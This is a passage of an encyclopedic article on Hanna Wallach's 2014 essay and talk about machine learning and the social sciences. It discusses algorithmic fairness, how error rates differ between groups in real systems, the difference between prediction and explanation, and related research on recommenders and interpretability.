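# Hanna Wallach's 2014 essay "Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences"

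## The 2014 workshop and Wallach's talk

*Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* is an essay by Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft. It is a near transcript of an invited talk she gave in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. She published it on Medium on 19 December. The talk was about applying machine learning to data about society and had four parts: data, questions, models and findings.

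This account of the talk relies on three documents. *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* is a short January 2015 notice from Microsoft Research. *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) is an eyewitness report by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil on the blog mathbabe. *Computational social science ≠ computer science + social data* (2018) is a Viewpoint article in which Wallach reworked the essay. It came out more than three years after the talk, so although it is good evidence of what Wallach thought in 2018, it is only weak evidence of what the audience heard in Montreal.

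Wallach came to the social sciences from machine learning, in which she has a doctorate from Cambridge. By 2014 she worked at Microsoft Research's New York laboratory and was a core faculty member of the new Computational Social Science Initiative at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Computational social science is the study of social phenomena using digitized data and computational and statistical methods. According to her Microsoft Research biography, Wallach worked with political scientists, sociologists and journalists to study how organizations function, using email networks, press releases, meeting transcripts and similar records. She is now a vice president and distinguished scientist at the same laboratory, in its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). She also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which she founded there in 2022 to measure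 the risks and capabilities of AI systems.

### The terms

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task without writing out the rule for it. For example, to build a program that sorts job applications, a firm can start with thousands of old applications, each marked with its decision. A procedure then adjusts the weight on each item (years of experience, degree, home address) until the program's decisions match the old ones as closely as possible. The old applications are the training data, and the finished rule is the model. A model that sorts cases into classes, such as "interview" and "reject", is a classifier. The model is liable to pick up any regularity in the training data, so if the firm used to turn women away, the model may do the same.

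In 2014, "big data" was a popular but loosely defined term. The Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), a White House review, used it for data too large, too varied or too fast-moving for older methods of capture and analysis to handle. This included clicks, purchases, phone locations and sensor readings, much of it about identifiable people who had not set out to supply it.

The words in the workshop's title are harder to define, and defining them was part of the workshop's purpose. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning community compilation*, a directory entry for the research community that grew up around the subject, lists the concerns as "non-discrimination, due process, and understandability", which match the three words fairly well. Fairness means that decisions do not disadvantage people because of their race, sex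 or membership of some other group. Accountability means that someone is responsible for a decision and that the people it affects can contest it. Transparency means that outsiders can find out how the decision was made. The entry's example of what goes wrong without accountability and transparency is an official or a company whose only justification is "the algorithm made me do it".

### The White House review

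That White House review directly prompted the workshop. President Obama ordered the review on 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming US signals intelligence, and gave his counselor John Podesta 90 days to study how big data was affecting government, business and private life. Podesta's group reported on 1 May. It focused mostly on privacy, and five of its six policy recommendations concern privacy or data security. But it also concluded that big data "can cause societal harms beyond damages to privacy", and singled out discrimination, which could happen without anyone intending it.

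One of their cases was Street Bump, an app Boston had developed that used a phone's motion sensor and location to report potholes to the city. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry a smartphone or download the app, so data from a public release could have steered repairs towards wealthier neighborhoods, even though nobody had built a bias into the software. The developers foresaw this and gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover every district equally.

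The other case is E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether a new employee may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that the system at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of US citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens, a rate seven times as high. A 2012 evaluation found that over five years the rate of initial mismatches had fallen by 60% for citizens and 30% for non-citizens. Podesta's group presented this as an improvement, and it was one for both citizens and non-citizens. The two percentages also imply that the ratio of the non-citizen rate to the citizen rate grew by three quarters, a change that can't be seen in the system's overall accuracy.

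The reviewers were blunter about opacity. They described a trade in consumer scores, which were similar to credit scores but unregulated. Companies didn't disclose what went into the scores, so people had little means of finding or contesting errors. The reviewers wrote that an algorithm can "mask prejudices while maintaining a patina of scientific objectivity". They mainly wanted the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and other civil rights and consumer agencies to acquire enough technical expertise to recognize discriminatory uses of big data and investigate violations of the law.

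### The workshop in Montreal

Moritz Hardt, then at IBM Research Almaden, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, took that recommendation to machine learning researchers. They held a one-day workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference. It became the first of the FAT/ML series, named for fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas cited the White House call for "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and wrote that the workshop "takes up this call". Podesta's group had been asking for expertise inside regulatory agencies, but Hardt and Barocas turned the request into a research agenda.

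The fairness workshop ran from 8:30 in the morning to 6:30 in the evening in one room on the fifth floor of the Palais des Congrès. The workshop book (NIPS, 2014) lists workshops the same Friday on Bayesian optimization, robotics, distributed matrix computation and deep learning, the last of which had four rooms. The book also contains what looks like an earlier draft of the announcement, which opens by proposing a workshop "on fairness in machine learning" and has little on opacity. In the version on the conference's website, the organizers added the White House's alarm about an "impenetrable set of algorithms".

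Hardt and Barocas asked machine learning researchers the same questions in both versions. They asked how a classifier could be highly accurate but free of discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness would be meaningful. They asked how to design classifiers that are expressive enough to capture complicated patterns but still easy for a person to interpret. They also asked whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew what signal it relied on. If a lender reveals that it rewards some habit, for example, applicants will soon adopt the habit without becoming more likely to repay. Finally, they asked for practical ways to test whether existing classifiers comply with a policy.

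O'Neil's report is the fullest account of the day, though with a hole at the start. Cancelled flights cost her the introduction and the first two talks, and she walked in halfway through Wallach's. Of the talks after that, O'Neil describes these:

- Michael Tschantz presented experiments with Anupam Datta in which simulated male users saw far more Google advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000, mostly for career coaching, than simulated female users who were otherwise identical.
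- Sorelle Friedler, working with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, gave a precise test for whether data still carry information about a trait such as race after its removal, and a repair that ranks people only within their own group.
- Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records from which an organization could prove that it had applied the same algorithm to everyone, whether or not the algorithm itself was fair.
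- David Robinson and Harlan Yu spoke about their work with civil rights groups and policy makers in Washington, where, the room concluded, a story about a wronged individual persuades better than statistics.

O'Neil then joined Rayid Ghani and Foster Provost on the closing panel. She had written beforehand, in mathbabe's *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014), that the panel would discuss real projects in which fairness, accountability and transparency "came into play, or should have". Provost described an algorithm that explains the decisions of another algorithm too complicated to read. Ghani described a system that warns teachers which students might drop out. The panel also argued over whether lenders should publish their credit scoring models.

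Most of this work fits the organizers' questions closely, with Robinson and Yu's the exception. Tschantz and Datta tested an existing system against a stated policy, Google's promises about what its advertisements would not use. Friedler's group offered a formal property and a method for achieving it, Felten and Kroll offered a protocol, and Provost offered a tool for interpretability.

### What Wallach added

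Hardt and Barocas had described fairness, accountability and transparency both as "challenging constraints on the practical application of machine learning" and as problems that might have "novel computational solutions". A constraint here is a condition that an engineer has to satisfy while pursuing another goal, usually accuracy, and a computational solution is a better algorithm. Both descriptions leave the problem for the people who build the models to solve.

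By O'Neil's account, Wallach also told the audience that social scientists should work with data scientists and machine learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that finance, for one, would ever have social scientists on hand. The proposal is directly relevant to the organizers' first question. Before anyone can write a fairness condition into an algorithm, someone has to decide which groups to compare, what counts as an error against them, and whether the training data record what people deserved or only how others had treated them. Answering these questions requires knowledge of a society and its institutions that a doctorate in machine learning does not provide.

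The contrast is easy to overstate. Hardt and Barocas invited Wallach, called their workshop interdisciplinary, promised discussion of "the key normative and legal issues at stake", and listed computational social science, policy and law among their speakers' fields. Neither O'Neil nor Microsoft Research presents the talk as a rebuke to the organizers. Still, the draft announcement in the NIPS workshop book shows that Hardt and Barocas had first thought of gathering "members of the computer science and machine learning community". Wallach belonged to that community, and she used her talk to recommend people from outside it.

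According to the notice from Microsoft Research, the talk's four headings were data, questions, models and findings, and Wallach spoke about how her move into computational social science had given her new insights into applying machine learning to real data about society. In a direct quotation about data, Wallach suggests that people worried about bias should attend to "the granular nature of big data", meaning the smaller populations inside a large collection, for whom the average pattern may not hold. O'Neil notes that Wallach sorted models into predictive, explanatory and exploratory. Neither source reports what she said under questions or findings.

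The headings follow the order in which a research project might run, from data to conclusions. They also cut across the usual division of labor in her field. *Computational social science and social computing*, an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, assigns research questions, data sources and data acquisition to social scientists, and models and tools to statisticians and computer scientists. By that division, half of Wallach's talk to a machine learning audience covered areas where the editorial considers social scientists more knowledgeable.

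### From the talk to the 2018 Viewpoint

Wallach returned to the essay for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. The Viewpoint went online on 21 February 2018 and appeared in the March issue. The publisher classifies it as opinion, without peer review, which suits a three-page argument from experience with ten references. It cites two works by the organizers of the 2014 workshop, Hardt's essay "How big data is unfair" and a law review article that Barocas wrote with Andrew Selbst.

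The new version reduces the four headings to three: goals, models and data. Questions became goals and moved to the front, while data moved from first place to last. There is no longer a heading for findings, although the article still includes advice that belongs under one, on representing uncertainty and finding out whom a model's errors affect. Wallach now opens by saying that computer scientists and social scientists want different things from data, and uses this difference to explain why they build different models and collect different data. She discusses fairness, which was the occasion for the talk, afterwards, presenting unfairness as a danger of applying models built for one profession's goals to data about human lives.

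The article also has two kinds of model instead of three, keeping prediction and explanation but dropping exploration. Wallach gives no reason for this there. She may have folded exploration into explanation, since she says in the article that explanations of observed data can generate new theories as well as test old ones, and looking for unsuspected patterns is one way to arrive at a new theory. Or she may have needed only two kinds of model to contrast two professions, since exploration belongs to neither in particular.

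## Data and questions: how good average results can hide failures

### Granularity and size

Computer scientists in 2014 were enthusiastic about big data, a name that emphasizes size. In the remark that Microsoft Research quoted, Wallach suggested looking instead at the data's granularity, meaning the smaller groups within it that may not follow the average pattern. For example, a bank's loan records include recent immigrants, widows and people under 25. A rule that predicts repayment well on average may be useless for one of these groups.

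By 2018 Wallach was also using the word for data that record individual people and their actions in fine detail. The two uses are connected because a bank needs records of each person, not just monthly totals, to pick out the widows and check how the rule affects them.

More data solves part of the problem. If the bank grows from 1,000 customers to a million and the mix stays the same, a group that makes up 2% of them grows from 20 people to 20,000, which is plenty to study. But a training procedure that minimizes the total number of errors will still give the group very little weight, because it remains 2% of the customers.

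O'Neil arrived too late to report on this part of the talk. The best statement of the reasoning from that time is *How big data is unfair*, an essay that Hardt, who co-organized the workshop, published in September 2014. Hardt later linked on a personal blog to "some interesting follow up by Hanna Wallach".

### Hardt's argument

Hardt wanted to refute the belief that machine learning is fair by default because equations know nothing about skin color. Deleting race from prejudiced training data does not help much, since a model can usually infer race from other details. Hardt then supposed that someone had found perfectly unbiased data, and argued that models could still be unfair:

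1. A classifier generally improves with the number of examples in its training data, so with fewer examples it does worse.
2. There is always proportionately less data about a minority than about the majority. This is the sample size disparity.
3. Models therefore tend to be worse for minorities, unless what they learn from the majority also holds for the minority.

The argument applies only where groups differ, and Hardt's example of a difference is names. If two groups behave alike, every extra example from one improves the model for both, so having fewer examples from the other does no harm.

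Suppose a social network wants to separate real user names from fake ones. Many white Americans share the same names, so among them a short, common name is probably real and a unique one looks suspicious. In some ethnic groups, names are far more diverse, and a long, unique name may well be real. A model trained mostly on white Americans learns to treat rare names as fake and wrongly applies that rule to these groups too. Training it on another million white American names would only reinforce the rule.

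The network could train a separate model for each group, but Hardt saw several obstacles. It would have to find out each user's ethnicity and act on it, which many people would object to. Minorities also overlap and have no clear boundaries. The computation is a problem too, because good algorithms exist for learning a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a single straight boundary, but Hardt knew of no efficient algorithm for learning an arbitrary combination of two such classifiers.

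Hardt was less convincing about the sample size disparity itself, which he thought would be hard to correct. He reasoned that any method of getting a better model out of less data would help the majority too. But data has diminishing returns. A model already trained on a million examples from the majority improves almost not at all with another thousand, while one trained on 500 from a minority may improve a lot. A minority also doesn't have to be as small a share of the data set as it is of the population, because the team building the data set can collect as many examples from that group as it can find and pay for.

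### What a 95% average can hide

Average accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, regardless of whom the errors affect. Hardt pointed out that a model with a 5% error rate might be right about every ordinary name and wrong about half of the ethnic ones. In 2018, Wallach used the same figures to describe a model that is always right for white men but right only half the time for women and minorities. Neither account of the 2014 talk mentions the example.

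The arithmetic is easy to follow with 1,000 people:

| Case | People in the minority | Errors on the minority | Errors on the majority | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 100 | 5 | 45 | 95% |
| All errors on the minority | 100 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Same failure, smaller minority | 20 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

In a yes-or-no decision, 50% accuracy is no better than tossing a coin. Hardt compared it to a college that assesses most applicants carefully but tosses a coin for minority applicants.

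When a model is perfect for the majority and right half the time for a minority that makes up a share *s* of the data, its average accuracy is 1 − *s*/2, so the smaller the minority, the higher the average. At a 2% share, fixing the failure completely would raise average accuracy by only one percentage point, which gives a team little reason to try. By the same formula, Wallach's example requires a data set in which women and minorities together make up only a tenth. That is far below their share of the general population, but it could be their share in the records of a profession that has long been white and male.

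The obvious remedy is to count errors separately for each group. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to and having enough people in each group, since an error rate measured on 20 people is very uncertain.

### Noise, bias and variance

A team that finds a gap between groups may not know what caused it. Some errors come from a bad model. Others are noise, meaning the available data do not determine the outcome, so no model could have predicted it. Hardt wrote that there was no principled method for telling the two apart.

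Four years later, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, supplied part of one. They define the level of discrimination, Γ, as the difference between two groups in some error rate, and show that it splits into three parts:

$$\Gamma = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the two groups. *N* is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. *B* is bias, the error that arises because the chosen type of model cannot fit a group's pattern. This statistical term has nothing to do with prejudice. *V* is variance, the error that comes from training on one particular sample, when another would have produced a somewhat different model. In Hardt's example, using one simple rule for two naming customs causes bias, having few minority names to learn from causes variance, and names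 that could as easily be real as fake cause noise.

A more flexible model reduces bias and more examples reduce variance, but only new kinds of information about each person reduce noise. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission an example where new information is needed. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's college. Members of some protected groups attend reputable colleges at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation alone will overlook more of the able people in those groups. A column about applicants' actual skills would help in a way that thousands more records with the same columns would not, but skills data costs money to collect, while the name of the college is free.

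Chen and colleagues tried their method on census data about 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, age and occupation, but not sex. When they increased the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners classified as low earners) shrank by 40%. Much of the gap therefore came from having too little data. From this trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

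The same data show that accuracy can mislead even when it is measured separately for each group. Women made up only a third of the sample, yet the model's overall error rate was about 8.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. This is probably because only 10% of the women earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men, so a model that called every woman a low earner would be right 90% of the time. But the model missed 45% of the women who did earn that much, compared with 39% of the men. Among executives and managers, it missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Hardt had suggested that accuracy could stand in for fairness, but by that standard the model was less fair to men.

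Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. White patients were 71% of that sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were 3%. Models therefore tend to be less accurate for groups with less data, but not always. The researchers also concede that noise and bias are hard to estimate when there are many variables, and that no estimate of noise is reliable without assumptions about the data, so Hardt's complaint is still partly valid. Variance is easier to estimate, by retraining the model on different samples, and is the part of the error that more data can reduce.

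### Labels that are wrong

All of this assumes that the training data record the right answers. Chen and colleagues expressly set aside the possibility that they do not, but it is central to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014). A hiring model is trained as if its labels, which mark which past applicants or employees were good, were correct. If the labels reflect an employer's prejudice, more records of the same kind will make the model reproduce that prejudice more faithfully. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to adjust historical data to remove it.

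On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, a reviewer of their article cites St. George's Hospital, which built a program to imitate its staff's assessments of medical school applicants. The program agreed with the staff 90% to 95% of the time, but the staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, so the high agreement rate showed how closely the program reproduced their discrimination.

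Biased labels also hide unfairness from developers who count errors by group. Developers usually test a model on data labeled in the same way as the training data. Passi and Barocas (2019) explain in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that a model trained on arrest records to predict crime will score well if it predicts arrests, even where the police arrest one race more readily than another for the same conduct. Such a model could be 95% accurate for every group and still be unfair.

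### Gaps in real systems

In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor published some of the early evidence that ordinary commercial software had such gaps. They tested programs that identify the language of a text. This is often the first step in analyzing social media, since an analyst studying American opinions may start by discarding everything that is not in English. From public tweets sent in 2013, they selected 10,000 whose wording and place of origin pointed strongly to African-American English and 10,000 that pointed to white authors. Nearly all were in English. They compared tweets of similar length because the language of short ones is harder to identify.

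On messages of five words or fewer, Twitter's program recognized 54.0% of the African-American messages as English and 73.7% of the white ones. Microsoft's recognized 87.6% and 94.2%, and the other two programs tested also did worse on the African-American messages. On messages of more than 15 words, every program was at least 95% accurate for both groups, and Twitter's was slightly better on the African-American ones. But 42% of the African-American messages in the full collection had five words or fewer. An analyst who relied on Twitter's labels for these short messages would undercount African-American opinions by 27% relative to white ones.

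Models have improved greatly since then, but gaps remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available speech recognition models, including recent ones built on large language models. In one of their data sets, Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences aloud, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. The researchers measured word error rate, the number of words a model changes, drops or adds as a percentage of the words spoken. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models.

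| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (oldest type) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (best average) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points |

Which of these models is fairest depends on the measure. Qwen's model makes the fewest errors of any model for Black speakers, but it makes three times as many for them as for white speakers. Whisper's gap between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance, but it makes more errors than Qwen's model for both. Choosing Whisper for Black speakers' sake would therefore give them more errors, which is a good reason to publish each group's error rate as well as the gap.

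With the Whisper models, too, a better average hid a worse result for one group. On a separate collection of recordings, the overall error rate fell from 16.6% with the small version to 11.0% with the large one. But for speakers with Indian accents it rose from 17.6% to 19.0%, because the large version often invented words or repeated phrases that nobody had said.

Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training data. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) partly attributes the gap for African-American English to training data dominated by mainstream American English. The best sign that more data would help comes from work on Jamaican Patois by Madden and colleagues, who assembled about 43 hours of recordings; their work is summarized in *TRIDENT* (2025). The large Whisper model had an error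 rate of 89% on Patois, while a medium-sized one given extra training on Patois had an error rate of 30%. Whisper was originally trained on some 680,000 hours of audio, so a relatively small addition made a large difference, and Hardt's pessimism about correcting the disparity looks overdone.

Facial recognition shows how misleading a group's own average can be. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. When a person's photograph was in the test database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was not in the database, the software should have returned nobody, but at one setting it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% combines rates of 0.4% for Black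 men and 9.9% for Black women. A stricter setting produced no false matches but missed 8% of the true ones.

The software was a 2020 version, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out, but police were running about 25,000 searches a month with it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that trained staff check every possible match. The department has also bought a replacement. In the laboratory's tests, some of the replacement's settings gave high accuracy with no significant differences between groups, so the gap was avoidable.

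### Collecting data to answer a question

Wallach's later work is the best guide to the talk's second heading, questions. In 2018 she contrasted how computer scientists and social scientists get their data. Computer scientists usually work with large digital data sets that someone has released for no particular purpose beyond machine learning research. Social scientists often collect their own data to answer a specific question, which takes so much labor that their data sets have traditionally been small.

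Wallach's example of combining data and questions comes from her own work with the political scientist Bruce Desmarais. They wanted to know how local officials communicate with one another and with the public, but no suitable data existed. North Carolina law requires county governments to keep their email and release it on request, so the researchers asked all 100 counties for three months of department managers' messages.

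They also used their records requests to run an experiment, which they and two colleagues describe in ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues, *Transparency by Conformity* (2017). It tested whether a county is more likely to release records when it knows that its peers have. According to NC SPIN's *Peer pressure produces good policy*, they first wrote to 40 randomly chosen counties, and eight had fully complied after 40 days. They then sent the same request to the other 60, and for half of those they added a note saying that a number of counties had already complied and naming the eight.

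The note seems to have worked. Collins reports in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent* that 35% of the counties that received it released their email, compared with 21% of those that did not, and that recipients replied a few days sooner on average. The effect was stronger in counties bordering one of the eight. With 30 counties in each half, the difference is only about four counties, which could easily happen by chance, but the other results also suggest that the note worked.

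It would have been hard to answer the question from existing public records requests, because counties that hear about their neighbors' disclosures may already be more open. Nobody could tell whether the news or the openness had made them comply. Here the researchers decided which counties received the note, so apart from the note, the two halves should have differed only by chance.

Twenty-five counties supplied more than half a million messages. This collection also has a gap, since counties that release their email may well communicate differently from counties that refuse. But the researchers know which 75 counties are missing and can compare them with the rest, while someone who downloads a ready-made data set often can't tell who is missing from it.

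### Choosing what to predict

Companies more often start with a vague goal and whatever data they already have, then look for a question that connects the two. Passi and Barocas observed this at a large American technology company, where one of them worked in the data science team for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

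The team had to turn the abstract idea of quality into something a model could predict. They first agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Since dealers had different standards, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so there was too little data to learn from.

The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team tried to predict whether someone's score was above 500. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which straddled that cutoff, and for them the model did little better than chance. Free outside data did not help, the team decided against paying for more, and two months later the project stopped. One business analyst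 blamed the people in the data, saying that there are few ways to have good credit and thousands of ways to have bad credit. Hardt made a similar point about names, that a varied group is harder to learn.

The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives most people a chance with some dealer, but it repeats whatever prejudices the dealers have shown in the past. The credit score version might introduce dealers to people they would otherwise have ignored, but anyone predicted to score below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not think either is clearly fairer. A high accuracy figure would not have shown which was fairer, because it would only have measured how well the model performed the task the team had chosen.

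The team never discussed the choice in those terms. It depended on the data they had, the price of the data they lacked and the needs of the business.

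## Models and findings: prediction, explanation and uncertainty

### Three kinds of model

Every version of CarCorp's problem was a prediction task, but people also build models for other purposes. O'Neil's report on mathbabe gives the names of Wallach's three kinds of model but not their definitions. In ordinary usage, a predictive model guesses data that nobody has seen yet, an explanatory model tests a reason for data that people have already seen, and an exploratory model looks for patterns that nobody knew to ask about. Wallach and Desmarais's records requests in North Carolina could have supplied all three:

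| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | The test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Past requests, and whether each county complied | A guess about whether a county will comply next time | How often the guesses are right on requests left out of the training data |
| Explanatory | Which counties received the note about their peers, and which complied | An estimate of how much the note raised compliance | Whether chance, or some other difference between the counties, could account for the result |
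| Exploratory | Half a million emails without labels | Groups of emails that use similar words | Whether the groups make sense to people who know county government, and suggest questions worth testing |

Exploratory models are the hardest to test because there is no right answer to compare them with.

*Modeling Social Systems* (Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three words, but takes exploring to mean working out what could happen in an imagined world. Its example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households with only a mild preference for neighbors like themselves end up in sharply divided areas. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in American cities, where most scholars blame long-term discrimination in policy, finance and urban development. Some people have still treated the model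 as an explanation and used it to suggest that segregation is inevitable or harmless.

### Needles and haystacks

In her 2018 Viewpoint for Communications of the ACM, which kept only prediction and explanation, Wallach recalled overhearing computer scientists and social scientists wonder how each other's work counted as research. She explained this with a remark by the political scientists Gary King and Dan Hopkins that computer scientists may want to find the needle in the haystack, such as the right web page for a search, while social scientists more often want to characterize the haystack.

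A model that is good at finding individual cases can be bad at describing the whole collection. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 emails a county receives are complaints, and that a classifier correctly labels 90% of the complaints and 90% of the other emails. It flags 45 complaints correctly and 95 other emails by mistake. This would help a clerk, who could find 45 of the 50 complaints by reading 140 emails instead of 1,000. But a researcher who counted the flags would conclude that 14% of the emails were complaints, when the true share is 5%.

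Wallach argued that prediction and explanation call for different models. When only predictive accuracy matters, a model can be as complicated as its builders like. Her example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 22 layers and millions of adjustable numbers. An explanatory model has to be simple enough for a researcher to connect its parts to a theory about causes.

Complex models may have less of an advantage over simple ones when predicting people's lives. Aldana and colleagues cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were similar and only narrowly beat a simple baseline. In a case like that, choosing a model that people can understand sacrifices little accuracy.

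### How much traffic do recommendations cause?

One of Wallach's examples of an explanatory question is how much activity on a site such as Amazon is due to its recommendations. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) answered it in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. About 30% of these people's visits to Amazon product pages came from clicks on recommendations.

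A model could predict those clicks almost perfectly without revealing how many visits the recommendations caused. For example, a customer looking at winter gloves might click on a recommended hat. The click is easy to predict because people who want gloves often want hats, but for the same reason the customer might have searched for a hat anyway. Measuring the recommendation's effect requires knowing what the customer would have done without it, which browsing records don't contain.

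Amazon could find out by switching recommendations off for randomly chosen customers, but such experiments can cost sales and annoy people. Sharma and colleagues looked for accidents that would serve the same purpose. They wanted days when visits to one product suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside it, through searches for example, stayed roughly level. Not every jump qualifies. When the writer George Saunders went on television to promote a new book, viewers may have become curious about his older books too, so clicks from the new book to the old ones might have replaced searches. If direct interest in the older books had stayed level, the extra clicks could be credited to the recommendations. The rate at which recommendations cause clicks is then

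$$\rho = \frac{\text{extra clicks on recommendations}}{\text{extra visits to the page}}$$

Say a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and one day it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. At that rate, recommendations cause only 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day. The other 9 come from people who would have found the product anyway.

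Those made-up numbers match the real result. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 jumps in traffic, each to at least five times the product's usual level. They estimated that ρ was about 3% and that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without recommendations. About 30% of visits came through recommendations, so by that estimate recommendations caused about 8% of traffic.

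They regard this as an upper limit, partly because customers would search harder if every recommendation on the site disappeared. But the products were not a random sample, since popular products and ebooks were overrepresented. The 8% figure also extends a result about one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", to all the others. Reassuringly, a randomized experiment with 600,000 users on a Latin American shopping site had found that recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%.

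### O'Neil's objection

O'Neil liked Wallach's three categories but doubted that every model would fall neatly into one of them, and gave recommenders as an example. People think of a recommender as predictive because it is used to guess what a customer will want, but many also rely on the assumption that a person's tastes come down to a few consistent dimensions. Their designers may look for these dimensions with principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined ones. In doing so, they are also exploring how human desire works. O'Neil added that one could call any model an exploration of whether its simplifying assumptions make sense, although the question is much less interesting for a simple linear regression.

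She was right about models, but the categories are still useful for labeling claims. Amazon's recommender makes predictions, its designers may learn about taste from it, and Sharma and colleagues asked a causal question about it. The claim that it causes 8% of traffic needs causal evidence, however well the recommender predicts. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto on the quantitative study of society, asks researchers to state whether they are claiming a description, a forecast, a causal effect or something else.

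### Combining prediction and explanation

Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, treat explanation and prediction as two separate scales, so a project can score high on both. One scale is how far the work tries to identify causes, and the other is how much it tests predictions of outcomes. Crossing the two gives four kinds of work, which questions about Amazon can illustrate:

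| | Little testing of predictions | Serious testing of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Not about causes** | Description: what share of visits follow a recommendation? | Prediction: which link will the next visitor click? |
| **About causes** | Explanation: how many visits do recommendations cause? | Integration: how far will traffic fall if Amazon removes recommendations next month? |

The fourth kind, integrative modeling, is rare, according to a summary by Watts's Computational Social Science Lab. It is also the riskiest for a theory, since the researcher has to predict the result of a change before seeing it. Sharma and colleagues came fairly close to this when they compared their estimate with the Latin American experiment, but that experiment had already ended and was run on a different site.

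To encourage such work, Hofman and colleagues suggest testing models outside the setting they came from, or alternating between explanatory and predictive modeling. They want researchers to label each result with its place in the table and its level of detail, and to register predictive analyses in advance. They also propose common tasks for comparing explanatory models, a familiar practice in machine learning. Wallach had mostly wanted computer scientists to learn from social scientists. Under this proposal, social scientists would also adopt computer scientists' habit of testing on unseen data, which can expose a theory that fits only past data.

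### Does interpretability help?

Wallach wrote in the Viewpoint that predictive models seldom need to be interpretable, but concluded that models of people should be, "even in predictive contexts". She worried that black boxes, models whose workings nobody can see or follow, would reinforce existing biases. She did not define interpretability there or offer evidence that it would help. But she and four colleagues at Microsoft Research were running experiments on this question, described in Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

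The researchers reasoned that nobody can adjust interpretability directly, so they varied two things that should increase it, using few features and showing the model's workings, and measured what people did. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other used eight features. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, and others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

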